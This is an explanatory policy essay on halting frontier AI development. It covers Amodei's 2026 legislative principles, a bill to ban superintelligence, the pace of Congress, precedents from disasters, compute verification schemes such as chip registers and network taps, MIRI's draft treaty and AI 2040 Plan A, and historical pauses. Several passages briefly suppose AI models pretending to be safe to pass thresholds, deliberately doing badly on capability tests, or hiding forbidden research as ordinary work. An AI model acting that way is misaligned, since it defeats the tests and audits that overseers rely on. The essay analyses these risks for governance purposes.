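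In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 American adults and found that 64% wanted developers either to wait until superhuman AI was proven safe and controllable or never to build it. Those who wanted developers to wait may have expected proof soon. In the pessimistic scenario there would never be such proof, so both answers would mean not building superhuman AI.

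Both surveys came before the Hugging Face attack. The 2026 CBS News survey found support for slowing development but not for stopping it, which suggests that the attack and the warnings that followed did not create a majority for a stop. Politicians would probably find more support for requiring developers to prove safety first than for a ban, even if the two had the same effect.

### What Amodei has proposed

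In June 2026 Amodei proposed compulsory testing for the most powerful models, with government power to block their release. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* quoted his view that a model's release "should be blocked or reversed" if the model failed to meet high safety standards. The rules would apply only to models whose training takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, from companies that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. Penalties would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations. Because the proposed power covers only deployment, a developer that could not release a model could still train a better one.

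On 30 November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Common Dreams reported that the risk assessments would come before a company trained an advanced model or used it internally, and so before its release.

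Press accounts differ on what power the government would have alongside the tests. According to Common Dreams, the government could block models it considered unsafe. The Business Times reported that officials could temporarily halt development of a model too powerful to contain easily. The second version would let them stop a training run, though apparently one model at a time.

The speed limit is designed as a delay, requiring a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. Even if building each model took no time, a 90-day wait would limit a company to about four generations a year, and a 60-day wait to about six. The rule would therefore matter most if AI systems began to improve themselves very quickly, and much less at the ordinary pace of development. Andrew Yoon of the safety non-profit CivAI called the waiting periods "too fast" and said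 that nothing in the proposals would stop progress from accelerating dramatically.

The fifth principle would require companies to meet safety thresholds before advancing. If alignment is unsolvable and the thresholds really test for safety, no company will ever meet them, and the rule would halt development indefinitely. Developers would have to prove that their systems are safe, so Anthropic would not have to prove that alignment is impossible. A legislator who believes alignment is solvable could vote for such a rule without expecting it to stop anyone for long.

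But a threshold works only if its test is reliable, and a model might pass by pretending to be safe. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argued that nobody can reliably determine a model's future dangers, so judging models case by case would let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". thezvi thought a company might likewise satisfy the risk assessments and audits only on paper unless someone independent decides what they must contain. Companies that kept failing would also press the government to lower the thresholds.

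Amodei still describes stopping or pausing AI as "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not get there first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes it can be made safe. The first reason does not apply to a halt that binds those states too, and the third does not hold in the pessimistic scenario. thezvi wants him to say outright whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included everyone. Governments would then know whether Anthropic objects to all halts or only to those that exempt its competitors.

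Charlie Bullock of LawAI agreed with much of the essay but said Anthropic should be judged by its lobbying, which had promoted only the weak industry draft in October. He suggested that Congress test Anthropic by writing the bill Amodei describes and seeing whether the company supports it.

### The bill to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have written a bill much closer to the plan in Anthropic's 2023 essay. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, unveiled on 23 September 2026, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had safety rules and a review process in place. It would also permanently ban superintelligence. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, could easily be modified to do so, or could plan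 and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Individuals who broke the law could face 20 years in prison, and companies could be dissolved.

The table compares what each proposal would stop.

| Proposal | What it would stop | Halt or delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, June: power to block deployment | The release of a dangerous model | Neither, since training could continue |
| Amodei, November: 60 to 90 day wait | The use of a new model to build its successor | Delay |
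| Amodei, November: power over unsafe models | Release or development, depending on the account | At most a temporary halt to one model |
| Amodei, November: safety thresholds | Further advances until a company meets them | A halt if nobody can meet them |
| Sanders and Casar: pause | Advanced AI development | A halt until the new agency is ready |
| Sanders and Casar: ban | Development and deployment of superintelligence | A permanent halt |

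The pause would end once the agency had rules, even if nobody had solved alignment. The ban would remain, but its definition would be hard to apply. Before a company finished training a model, officials would have to judge what it would be able to do, and lawyers would argue over whether the ban covered a system that matched people at most office work but failed at some simple tasks.

Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) said it was unlikely to pass the Republican Congress. At the end of November, Casar was still campaigning for it. If it hasn't passed when the new Congress begins in January, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democratic control of Congress could help it get a hearing, but it is unlikely to become law while Trump can veto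 it.

### How fast could a law arrive?

The EU took more than five years to gain its powers over general-purpose models. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and could enforce the rules on these models only from August 2026.

Congress has moved slowly even on much milder legislation. On 4 June 2026 Obernolte and his Democratic colleague Lori Trahan published a 269-page draft on AI. It would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so they divided it into smaller bills. Eleven cleared one committee in July. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none had reached the House floor by 17 September, and that Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow".

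The part on frontier models, the FRONTIER Act, went to another committee. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote on a combined package in December. By the end of November, Trahan was rewriting the frontier bill, possibly without him. The original bill would require developers to publish safety plans, report incidents and accept outside review. Those requirements would help officials notice a danger but would not stop a training run.

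AI developers work on a shorter timetable. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April and released its successor in June. In September, Amodei gave a timeline of 6 to 12 months for agents that might take over the internet, which means between March and September 2027. If the next Congress starts work on a bill in January and moves no faster than Obernolte and Trahan did, the bill will still be waiting for a floor vote in July.

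Congress could avoid most of this delay by granting the power in advance. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft bill that would let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A similar power over training would let an agency respond to a warning in hours, as Commerce did with Fable 5, but on firmer legal ground. Such a power could also be abused. Rozenshtein wanted Congress to set standards and a defined process, and Amodei asked for protection against political favouritism. Both requests look reasonable after the government restricted one company's models and left comparable ones alone.

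### Would a disaster change their minds?

People who expect governments to act in time often assume that a serious accident will come first. Some precedents support this view. On 11 September 2001, American authorities grounded civilian aircraft within hours of the attacks, and 45 days later President George W. Bush signed the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded surveillance powers. Many of its provisions came from earlier proposals that had lacked support. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in March 2011, Germany took its oldest reactors offline within days, and its parliament voted that summer to close the rest by 2022.

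If a comparable AI disaster happened, several bills would already be written, the public would already be worried, and there would be a recent precedent for taking a model offline. Congress could pass one of those bills in weeks if both parties wanted to.

Other cases are less encouraging. France and the United States kept their reactors running after the Fukushima accident. When a Boeing 737 MAX crash killed 189 people in October 2018, American regulators issued new instructions to pilots but let the aircraft keep flying. They grounded it only after a second crash killed 157 people the following March, and by then many other countries had already done so. After an AI disaster, regulators might have none of the advantages they had in the Boeing case: clear legal power, a suspect part and plenty of other aircraft for airlines to use.

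Members of Congress quickly introduced two bills in response to the Hugging Face attack, but neither had become law more than four months after it. Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill on testing the day OpenAI admitted responsibility. Two days later, a Democrat and a Republican introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to be able to shut down their most powerful systems (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). This is only a weak test of whether governments would order a halt, because the attack did little damage and killed nobody.

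Whether governments ordered a halt would depend largely on what caused the disaster. If criminals used a model to attack hospitals, the public might demand stronger safeguards and better defences, and officials might want more capable AI to provide them. If a model acted on its own, governments would have a better reason to stop training, but its developer would probably identify a faulty test or a missing safeguard and promise to fix it. Regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX for 20 months, then let it fly again because they accepted Boeing's changes to the software.

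After a clear disaster, governments would therefore probably withdraw models quickly and might pause training for some months. A lasting halt would require them to reject every proposed repair, including those from companies that had not caused the disaster. The disaster would also have to be large enough to persuade a president and Congress, but still leave them able to control the systems responsible.

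## Could a worldwide halt be enforced for long enough?

If the United States ordered a halt, only developers within reach of American law would have to stop. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the paper estimates that the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years.

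Scher and his colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has warned about superintelligence since the 2000s. Their paper contains a draft treaty for a worldwide halt. The AI Futures Project published a rival plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026. Both plans depend on the United States and China agreeing to stop and being able to check each other's compliance.

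### What a halt would have to cover

Developers can make AI more capable in several ways, so a halt that blocked only one of them would push work into the others. It would have to cover at least:

- large training runs, in which thousands of chips work together for weeks or months to produce a new model;
- further training of existing models, which can add new abilities for a fraction of the original computing power;
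- research by AI systems, which could look for better training methods while appearing to do ordinary work;
- chip production, because new chips add to the stock that inspectors have to track and shorten the time a country would need to build a dangerous system after leaving the agreement;
- openly released models, which people could go on training after downloading them.

In August 2025, Scher and colleagues at MIRI thought that existing models were not obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence much, so their draft treaty could concentrate on training. But by autumn 2026, Anthropic's own use of AI was probably the main reason for the faster progress that METR had found at the company. A halt that began now would therefore also have to control what companies do with the models they already have. Scher's team warned that this would require more invasive checks,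 which might become impossible if capabilities grew much further first.

### How inspectors could check

Most proposals for verification (checking compliance without relying on a party's word) begin with chips. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised, expensive chips, and the United Nations advisory brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) called computing power one of the most promising things to verify.

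Very few companies make these chips. Nvidia designs the vast majority, TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes a machine needed to produce them. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a registered data centre. China is building its own supply chain, so its factories would have to admit inspectors too.

A register of new chips would miss those that buyers already own. Governments could trace many of them through sales records, but smaller sites are harder to find. MIRI's team thinks that a data centre with the computing power of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips is hard to hide, and that intelligence services could probably find one with the power of 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and they expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

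Energy use helps to locate large data centres because they draw a lot of power and give off a lot of heat, but a small site's consumption would not stand out from a factory's. Energy use reveals less about what the chips are doing, because a data centre training a new model can look much like one busy answering customers' questions.

Training with 2025 methods needs much faster connections between chips than answering questions does, so inspectors at a registered data centre could insist on slow cables. The company could go on serving customers, but large training runs would be impractical.

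To find out what the chips computed, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes attaching a device called a network tap to every wire that carries data between a group of chips and the outside world. The taps compute hashes of the data, so an auditor can later demand the original and confirm that the operator has not altered it. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design in which auditors then choose records at random and re-run the work on isolated machines. This can show whether the chips were training a model or using one, and whether they ran only approved models.

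Random checks can catch cheating without examining every record. If 1% of a data centre's records showed forbidden work, an auditor who checked 300 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one that did. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that summary figures, such as the total computing power behind a model or the share of chips doing training, would not be enough to expose secret development.

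The taps are not ready for this use. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists open questions, such as whether an optical signal needs amplifying after a tap splits it and whether manufacturers could make enough fast taps in time. Taps also can't help inspectors monitor a data centre they don't know about.

Governments may refuse to let foreigners near military computers. MIRI's draft treaty would allow less intrusive checks at sensitive sites, which makes it easier to sign but also easier to break. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules on AI inside weapons and other mobile devices.

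Embedded evaluators could notice things that no device records, such as a team quietly working on a forbidden method. MIRI's draft would add interviews with researchers and protection for whistleblowers. The draft estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, so intelligence agencies could track many of them. But an evaluator at Anthropic would learn little about a secret government laboratory, which would have no reason to admit outsiders.

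Some monitoring could start immediately, with inspectors living near the data centres or watching over chips that operators had switched off. More reliable remote checks would take longer. The MIRI team expects chips with strong built-in monitoring to take another two to five years to develop. In June 2026, Anthropic called for the world to have the option of pausing, but that option will be much weaker if nobody builds the monitoring equipment beforehand.

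### Two plans for a halt

MIRI's draft would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. That is a tenth of the threshold for Amodei's proposed testing rules, and a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and could use only techniques on an approved list. The limit for further training of older models would be 10²³ operations.

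Countries would have 120 days to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into registered facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. The limit also fits the caps on training, because the MIRI team estimates that 16 H100s could perform 10²² operations in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴.

Limits on chips would not be enough if researchers kept finding ways to do more with less computing power. The treaty would therefore restrict research into better general training methods and more efficient AI chips, while allowing work on narrow applications such as medical diagnosis. The MIRI team admits that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

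Plan A allows AI to keep advancing after an initial pause. It takes the form of a year-by-year story, which AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes as a recommendation and not a prediction. In the story, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explained the main steps in *Introducing Plan A* (2026):

1. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips.
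2. They trace an estimated 98.5% of existing chips.
3. They move these chips to data centres that each other's auditors can inspect.
4. From the early 2030s, companies train more capable models under a ceiling that both countries raise together.
5. In the mid-2030s they pause at roughly the level of the most brilliant people, and use these AIs to work on alignment inside heavily guarded data centres.

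According to hardlyworking1, in *Executive summary*, all new training also stops at the start while the countries negotiate.

The plans' penalties also differ. MIRI's draft starts with diplomatic pressure and economic sanctions, and lets countries escalate to other ways of disrupting a dangerous project. Under Plan A, the data centres built since the deal began are destroyed if it collapses. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with the project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, mentions two ways to do this. Each country could hold a remote kill switch for the other's new data centres, or each could build its new data centres in a third country, where its rival could destroy them without attacking the owner's territory. The summary suggests Mongolia for American data centres and Canada for Chinese ones.

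| | MIRI's draft treaty | AI 2040: Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on training | 10²⁴ operations for new models, 10²³ for further training of old ones | A complete pause at first, then a rising ceiling on capability |
| Chips under inspection | Every group more powerful than 16 H100s | About 98.5% of existing chips, plus new ones |
| Inspectors | American and Chinese inspectors, coordinated by an international body | Each country's auditors in the other's data centres |
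| Penalties | Sanctions, then other forms of disruption | Destruction of data centres built since the deal |
| End of the halt | When alignment research has a record of success, possibly after decades | Superintelligence in about 2040 |

A limit on computing power is easier to enforce than a limit on capability, because an inspector can estimate the size of a training run before it starts. The MIRI team would rather limit capability, but nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it. Plan A's capability ceiling would depend on tests, and a model might deliberately do badly on them.

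Plan A suits a near-pessimistic world. If alignment is unsolvable, researchers would still not have solved it in 2040, and the two countries would have to keep the ceiling in place indefinitely, with AIs as capable as the best human researchers already running in their data centres. MIRI's lower limit leaves a wider margin, but its conditions for ending the halt would never be met in a pessimistic world either.

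### Why a fixed limit weakens with time

The same amount of computing power produces a better model each year because researchers keep finding more efficient training methods. Scher and colleagues use an estimate of 3x a year from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, *Algorithmic progress in language models*. After four years at that rate, a given amount of computing power could train a model that would have needed 3 × 3 × 3 × 3, or 81, times as much at the start. A treaty that still allowed 10²⁴ operations would by then permit models that would have taken about 8 × 10²⁵ operations when the halt began.

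If efficiency improved 6x a year, a given amount of computing power would achieve as much after four years as about 1,300 times that amount did at the start. This rate is an illustrative fast case, slightly above the range in the Ho study. The study's central estimate was that the computing power needed for a given result halves every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. Halving every five months is equivalent to about 5.3x a year.

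These gains would also weaken the limit on unregistered chips. On the first day of the halt, 16 H100s would need two years to train a model at the cap. Four years into the halt, the same chips could train an equally capable model in nine days at the slower rate, or in about half a day at the faster rate.

The treaty's limits could be lowered in response. At 3x a year, the cap after four years would have to fall from 10²⁴ to about 1.2 × 10²² operations, close to the level below which the draft requires no permission. To keep small groups of chips as harmless as they were at the start, the 16-chip limit would have to fall to a fifth of one chip. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary consumer computers, and the MIRI team considers such monitoring wrong even if it is possible.

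A halt might slow these gains considerably. The past rate came from a fast-growing industry that could test ideas on ever larger training runs and earn a lot from the ones that worked. A halt would end the large experiments and remove much of the money. If it also covered research by AI systems, researchers would lose their most productive assistants.

However, small experiments would remain legal, and new ideas are much easier to hide than data centres. Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 7.2, equal to almost two years of progress at the usual rate. Even if a halt slowed efficiency gains to 1.5x a year, the same computing power would do the work of 5 times as much after four years and 58 times as much after ten. Slower progress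 could therefore make a halt of a few years workable, but a permanent halt would require progress to stop almost completely.

### Hidden chips and broken agreements

Alexander assumes that a country would hide the 1.5% of chips that Plan A fails to trace. If a country owned chips equivalent to a million H100s, it would hide the equivalent of 15,000. At the speed MIRI assumes, those chips could together reach the 10²⁴ cap in about 19 hours. But the country would probably have to scatter them across many sites to avoid detection, which would make training slower and harder.

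The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project of this kind would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, but the estimate is shaky. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the team reported "substantial uncertainty" about secret projects and said its members had different intuitions about them.

Agreements also break down for reasons other than cheating. Alexander cites New START, the nuclear arms treaty that Russia suspended in 2023 during the war in Ukraine and that expired in 2026, and the Iran nuclear deal, which barely lasted two years. He concludes that a deal on AI should achieve its purpose within a decade or two. According to hardlyworking1, the project expects a permanent pause to fall apart within a few years or decades and the race to resume, perhaps in worse conditions.

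Even a small annual risk of collapse adds up. To illustrate, an agreement with a 5% chance of collapsing each year would have an 81% chance of lasting four years, a 60% chance of lasting ten and only an 8% chance of lasting fifty. Cutting the annual risk to 1% would raise the fifty-year figure to 61%. But an agreement that faces any steady risk of collapse will almost certainly collapse eventually.

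A temporary halt may be acceptable in a near-pessimistic world, because it has to last only until alignment research succeeds. The MIRI team thinks even a five-year halt could substantially reduce the risk, though it might not be enough. In a pessimistic world, a halt that eventually failed would only postpone the disaster. People might still value several extra decades, but Anthropic's plan was to prevent dangerous AI from being built at all.

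### What the United States and China have agreed

No treaty like MIRI's is under negotiation, but the two governments have begun to talk. After Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, they announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the dialogue was due to meet by November. China's foreign ministry confirmed both measures, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*

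The White House had not given a starting date for the channel, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek news article. It was also unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what information each country would share. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said both governments would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents.

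By 11 November the agenda for the talks had widened slightly. Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries also expected to share best practices for testing advanced models before release. None of these measures limits training, but they could still be useful first steps. MIRI's own plan begins with transparency and confidence-building, and two countries that trusted the same tests would find it easier to agree on a limit.

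Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results may already be close to the most that current relations allow. He said China was behind in AI but close enough to believe it could catch up. MIRI estimated in 2025 that the gap was six months, though that may be out of date. A gap of roughly that size would make both countries reluctant to stop, because the United States would fear losing its lead and China would fear being held in second place.

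Alexander thinks China might agree anyway, because a joint ceiling would give it a tie in a race it is losing. The United States would have to give up its advantage, as the MIRI team acknowledges. American leaders would have little reason to protect that advantage if they believed alignment was unsolvable, since the winner would lose control of its own system. But they would also have to be confident that Chinese leaders believed this too.

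Better inspection would only partly help with that. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that it cannot give a government a reason to stay in an agreement as technology, leaders and the balance of power change. He says each country would still have to trust the inspectors, the monitoring equipment and the other side's first declaration of its chips. He also writes that, according to Plan A's own assessment, much of the necessary technical work has not started or is not on track.

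Other countries would also have to join. The MIRI team expects most of them to follow the United States and China, partly because only members could buy AI chips. That would be a strong incentive as long as the two countries controlled the supply and training still needed large numbers of chips.

### Concentrated power and the risk of war

A treaty that tracks chips, monitors researchers and bans some kinds of research would give governments powers they could abuse. For example, officials could use inspections to steal trade secrets, or call a critic's work forbidden research. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement expected governments to go further and take over the AI companies, reasoning that a government that believed in superintelligence would not leave it to private companies.

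The MIRI team accepts that its treaty creates some risk of authoritarian rule but considers the current course more dangerous. They argue that if a company built an aligned superintelligence, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. The team would limit abuse of the treaty by defining its powers narrowly, requiring transparency and making several countries share control.

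Their comparison assumes that somebody can align a superintelligence, because nobody could use an uncontrollable one to rule. In a pessimistic world, the choice is between the risk of government abuse and the risk of losing control of AI. Extinction would be worse than most bad government, so the case for enforcement is stronger there. But the enforcement powers would have to last as long as the halt, and citizens would have to trust every future government with them. If the halt were temporary, the powers could at least expire with it.

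Enforcement could also start a war. A nuclear-armed country might treat an attack on its data centres like any other attack, and the accusation behind it might rest on mistaken intelligence. The MIRI team replies that gathering chips in known places makes them easier to disable without much collateral damage, and that the risk of losing them should deter cheating. Plan A's kill switches and foreign data centres would reduce the danger further, since a country could enforce the deal without bombing its rival.

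These arrangements would work best early on. Once hospitals, banks and armies depended on the new data centres, a country could threaten to switch off its rival's in a dispute over trade or territory. A government that expected such a threat might secretly build replacements. A country that depended on its data centres would also be reluctant to carry out the penalty for a minor violation, because its rival could destroy those data centres in return.

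## Have the makers of a dangerous technology stopped it before?

Nobody has yet tried to halt AI worldwide, but makers of other technologies have tried to stop their work after learning that it might be dangerous. Four well-documented cases are DuPont's withdrawal from chemicals that damage the ozone layer, a 1974 pause in genetic engineering, a 1939 plan to keep nuclear research secret, and two pauses in research on dangerous viruses. We can't calculate a success rate from these cases, because they are famous for the attempt to stop, and makers who ignored a warning or quietly dropped a project are much harder to count.

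### DuPont's pledge

The American chemical company DuPont was the world's largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, which manufacturers used in refrigerators, air conditioners, foam and aerosol sprays. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. The ozone layer blocks ultraviolet rays that can cause skin cancer. Nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone.

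DuPont responded with a public promise. A Greenpeace paper, *Du Pont*, quotes the company's advertisement in the New York Times of 30 June 1975, which said "we are prepared to stop production of the offending compounds" if reputable evidence showed that some of these chemicals endangered health by depleting ozone. Smith (1998) gives almost the same wording and also quotes a firmer version from testimony to Congress, in which DuPont said it "will stop production". Neither version specified what evidence would be enough or who would judge it, and neither does Anthropic's promise to stop.

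Some of DuPont's customers acted sooner. By its own account, SC Johnson, which makes household products, removed CFCs from its aerosols on 17 June 1975, although critics wanted it to wait for a longer study. Other companies followed, and in 1978 the United States banned most uses of CFCs in aerosols. European producers kept making CFCs. According to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), DuPont and other American producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market because of the American ban. DuPont later acknowledged that world CFC production had climbed back to its mid-1970s level.

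For a while the danger also seemed smaller. In reports from the early 1980s, the National Academy of Sciences lowered the predicted loss of ozone from 10–15% to 2–4%, and DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. DuPont's own scientists concluded the following year that growing CFC production would cause significant ozone loss. The company began to support worldwide limits but kept making CFCs. In September 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve production over about a decade.

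### DuPont's refusal and reversal

On 22 February 1988, three senators reminded DuPont of its pledge. Its chairman, Richard Heckert, replied on 4 March that the pledge still stood but that "scientific evidence does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions", as the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer* reported. On 15 March, an international panel of scientists published evidence that the ozone layer over the Northern Hemisphere had thinned by 1.7–3% since 1969. On 24 March, DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs completely, but gave no end date.

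Heckert said that the company had acted as soon as it had hard evidence, and the timing supports him. The panel's only member from industry was a DuPont scientist, so the company did not have to take outsiders' word for the result.

Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont had effectively made the decision in 1986, for commercial reasons. CFCs had become a cheap commodity with thin profit margins. Substitutes would sell for 5 to 10 times as much, and only a few large chemical companies could make them. But customers would not pay those prices while they could still buy CFCs, so DuPont needed governments to restrict them. It also wanted to be sure that European producers would gain no advantage from the treaty.

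DuPont probably acted in March 1988 because of the new evidence, and the prospect of substitutes meant it could afford to. CFCs brought in about $600 million a year, only 2% of the company's sales. DuPont still expected to need about five years to test substitutes for refrigeration and build factories for them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* (1988).

In 1990 governments agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and the United States later brought its own deadline forward to the end of 1995. Smith found that DuPont was still making CFCs in 1995, 20 years after its advertisement. The company said the American government had asked it to continue because some users still had no substitute. The phase-out eventually worked, and INSEAD's *DuPont's Choice* (2026) credits it with helping the ozone layer heal.

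### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put genes from a virus that causes animal tumours into *E. coli*, a bacterium that commonly lives in the human gut. Biologists call DNA joined from different organisms recombinant DNA. Robert Pollack, a biologist who taught a course Mertz attended, feared that the altered bacteria might escape and make people ill. Berg could not rule this out, and the laboratory gave up the experiment. Within about two years, other scientists were planning the same kind of work, and Berg told Time's *Doomsday* that he was "really shocked".

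On 26 July 1974 Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment:

- giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins;
- joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria or other cells.

The scientists who called for a moratorium on some recombinant DNA research conceded that the risk was "potential rather than demonstrated". Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* and Berg and Singer's *The recombinant DNA controversy* (1995) both call the moratorium "universally observed". However, Berg and Singer had helped to organise the response, and nobody was inspecting laboratories.

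The moratorium lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and decided, though not unanimously, that the research could resume under strict rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued the rules in July 1976. They required more containment for experiments that seemed more dangerous. The strictest laboratories had airlocks, and some experiments had to use bacteria so weakened that only one in 100 million was likely to survive outside the laboratory. Congress passed no law, but the NIH paid for most of this research and could withhold the money.

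Mertz lost more through the caution than most. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes how another of Berg's students, John Morrow, carried out a pioneering gene-cloning experiment in 1973 with the more senior scientists Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer. Cohen and Boyer obtained the patents on the method, and Mertz's contribution went unrecognised. Stanford applied for a patent in November 1974, during the moratorium. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, and researchers at his university later broke the new safety rules in the race to clone the gene for insulin. One breach is weak evidence, but it suggests that scientists found restraint harder once they could make money from the work.

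The danger turned out to be small. By 1995 scientists had done millions of these experiments, and Berg and Singer knew of no documented harm to public health. The moratorium was therefore never tested in the hardest case, in which the scientists at Asilomar concluded that no containment was good enough.

### Szilard and the fission papers

In January 1939 physicists in America learned that a neutron, a particle found in atomic nuclei, could split a uranium nucleus. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, realised that if each split released more than one new neutron, the process might sustain itself and perhaps power a bomb. He had worried about chain reactions for over five years. He had patented his early ideas to keep some control over them, but British physicists suspected he wanted money, according to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*.

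Szilard wanted laboratories outside the dictatorships to share their results privately and keep them out of the journals. He did not ask anyone to stop the research. On 2 February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the main French group, but said only that he might send a cable if American physicists agreed on a plan. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, thought secrecy was wrong and did not mention it when he wrote to Joliot two days later. No cable had come by March, when the French group published its finding that splitting uranium releases neutrons.

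Szilard and his friends kept trying. Fermi reluctantly agreed to hold back Columbia's results. On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, another refugee physicist, cabled Paris to propose that scientists still send their papers to journals, to establish who had made each discovery first, but that the journals delay printing them. Prominent British physicists and a group in Washington agreed to cooperate.

The French refused, for several reasons:

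- they believed in open science;
- they expected somebody else to publish first, which could cost them funding for work on nuclear power;
- they doubted that anyone could keep the results from Germany;
- they thought the plan came only from two refugees with little standing at Columbia;
- a mistaken press report had led them to think that Americans had already published the key result.

On 22 April Joliot's team published an estimate that each split nucleus released three to four neutrons. The paper alarmed scientists in Britain and Germany, who alerted their governments, and both countries began official research. Joliot wrote to Szilard that month, in correspondence collected in Joliot and Szilard, that he agreed with a pact in principle but that it would work only if it covered every laboratory able to do the research. Rival AI companies deciding on a joint stop would face the same problem.

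A year later the physicists did keep secrets. In the spring of 1940, Columbia's George Pegram asked Fermi not to publish his finding that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. German scientists measured carbon's absorption wrongly, abandoned it and spent the war short of the alternative, heavy water, which was rare. In June the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee before printing them. Within weeks the committee was censoring American fission research, with no government involvement.

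By then German troops were overrunning France, and physicists who had opposed secrecy were changing their minds. Breit also had an official position that Szilard lacked, and he could control publication through a small number of editors. But he controlled only publication, and American and British scientists went on to build the atomic bomb, partly because they feared Germany would build it first.

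### The pauses in virus research

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers use ferrets because the animals catch and spread flu much as people do. Critics feared that the virus might escape or someone might copy the method to make a weapon. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in this kind of work to allow time for discussion.

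The researchers extended the pause, which lasted about a year. Both teams published their results in full during that time. In January 2013 the researchers declared that the pause had served its purpose and that work could resume in countries that had settled their rules. They had never required proof that the experiments were safe before ending the pause. They decided for themselves when to resume, and they wanted to continue the work.

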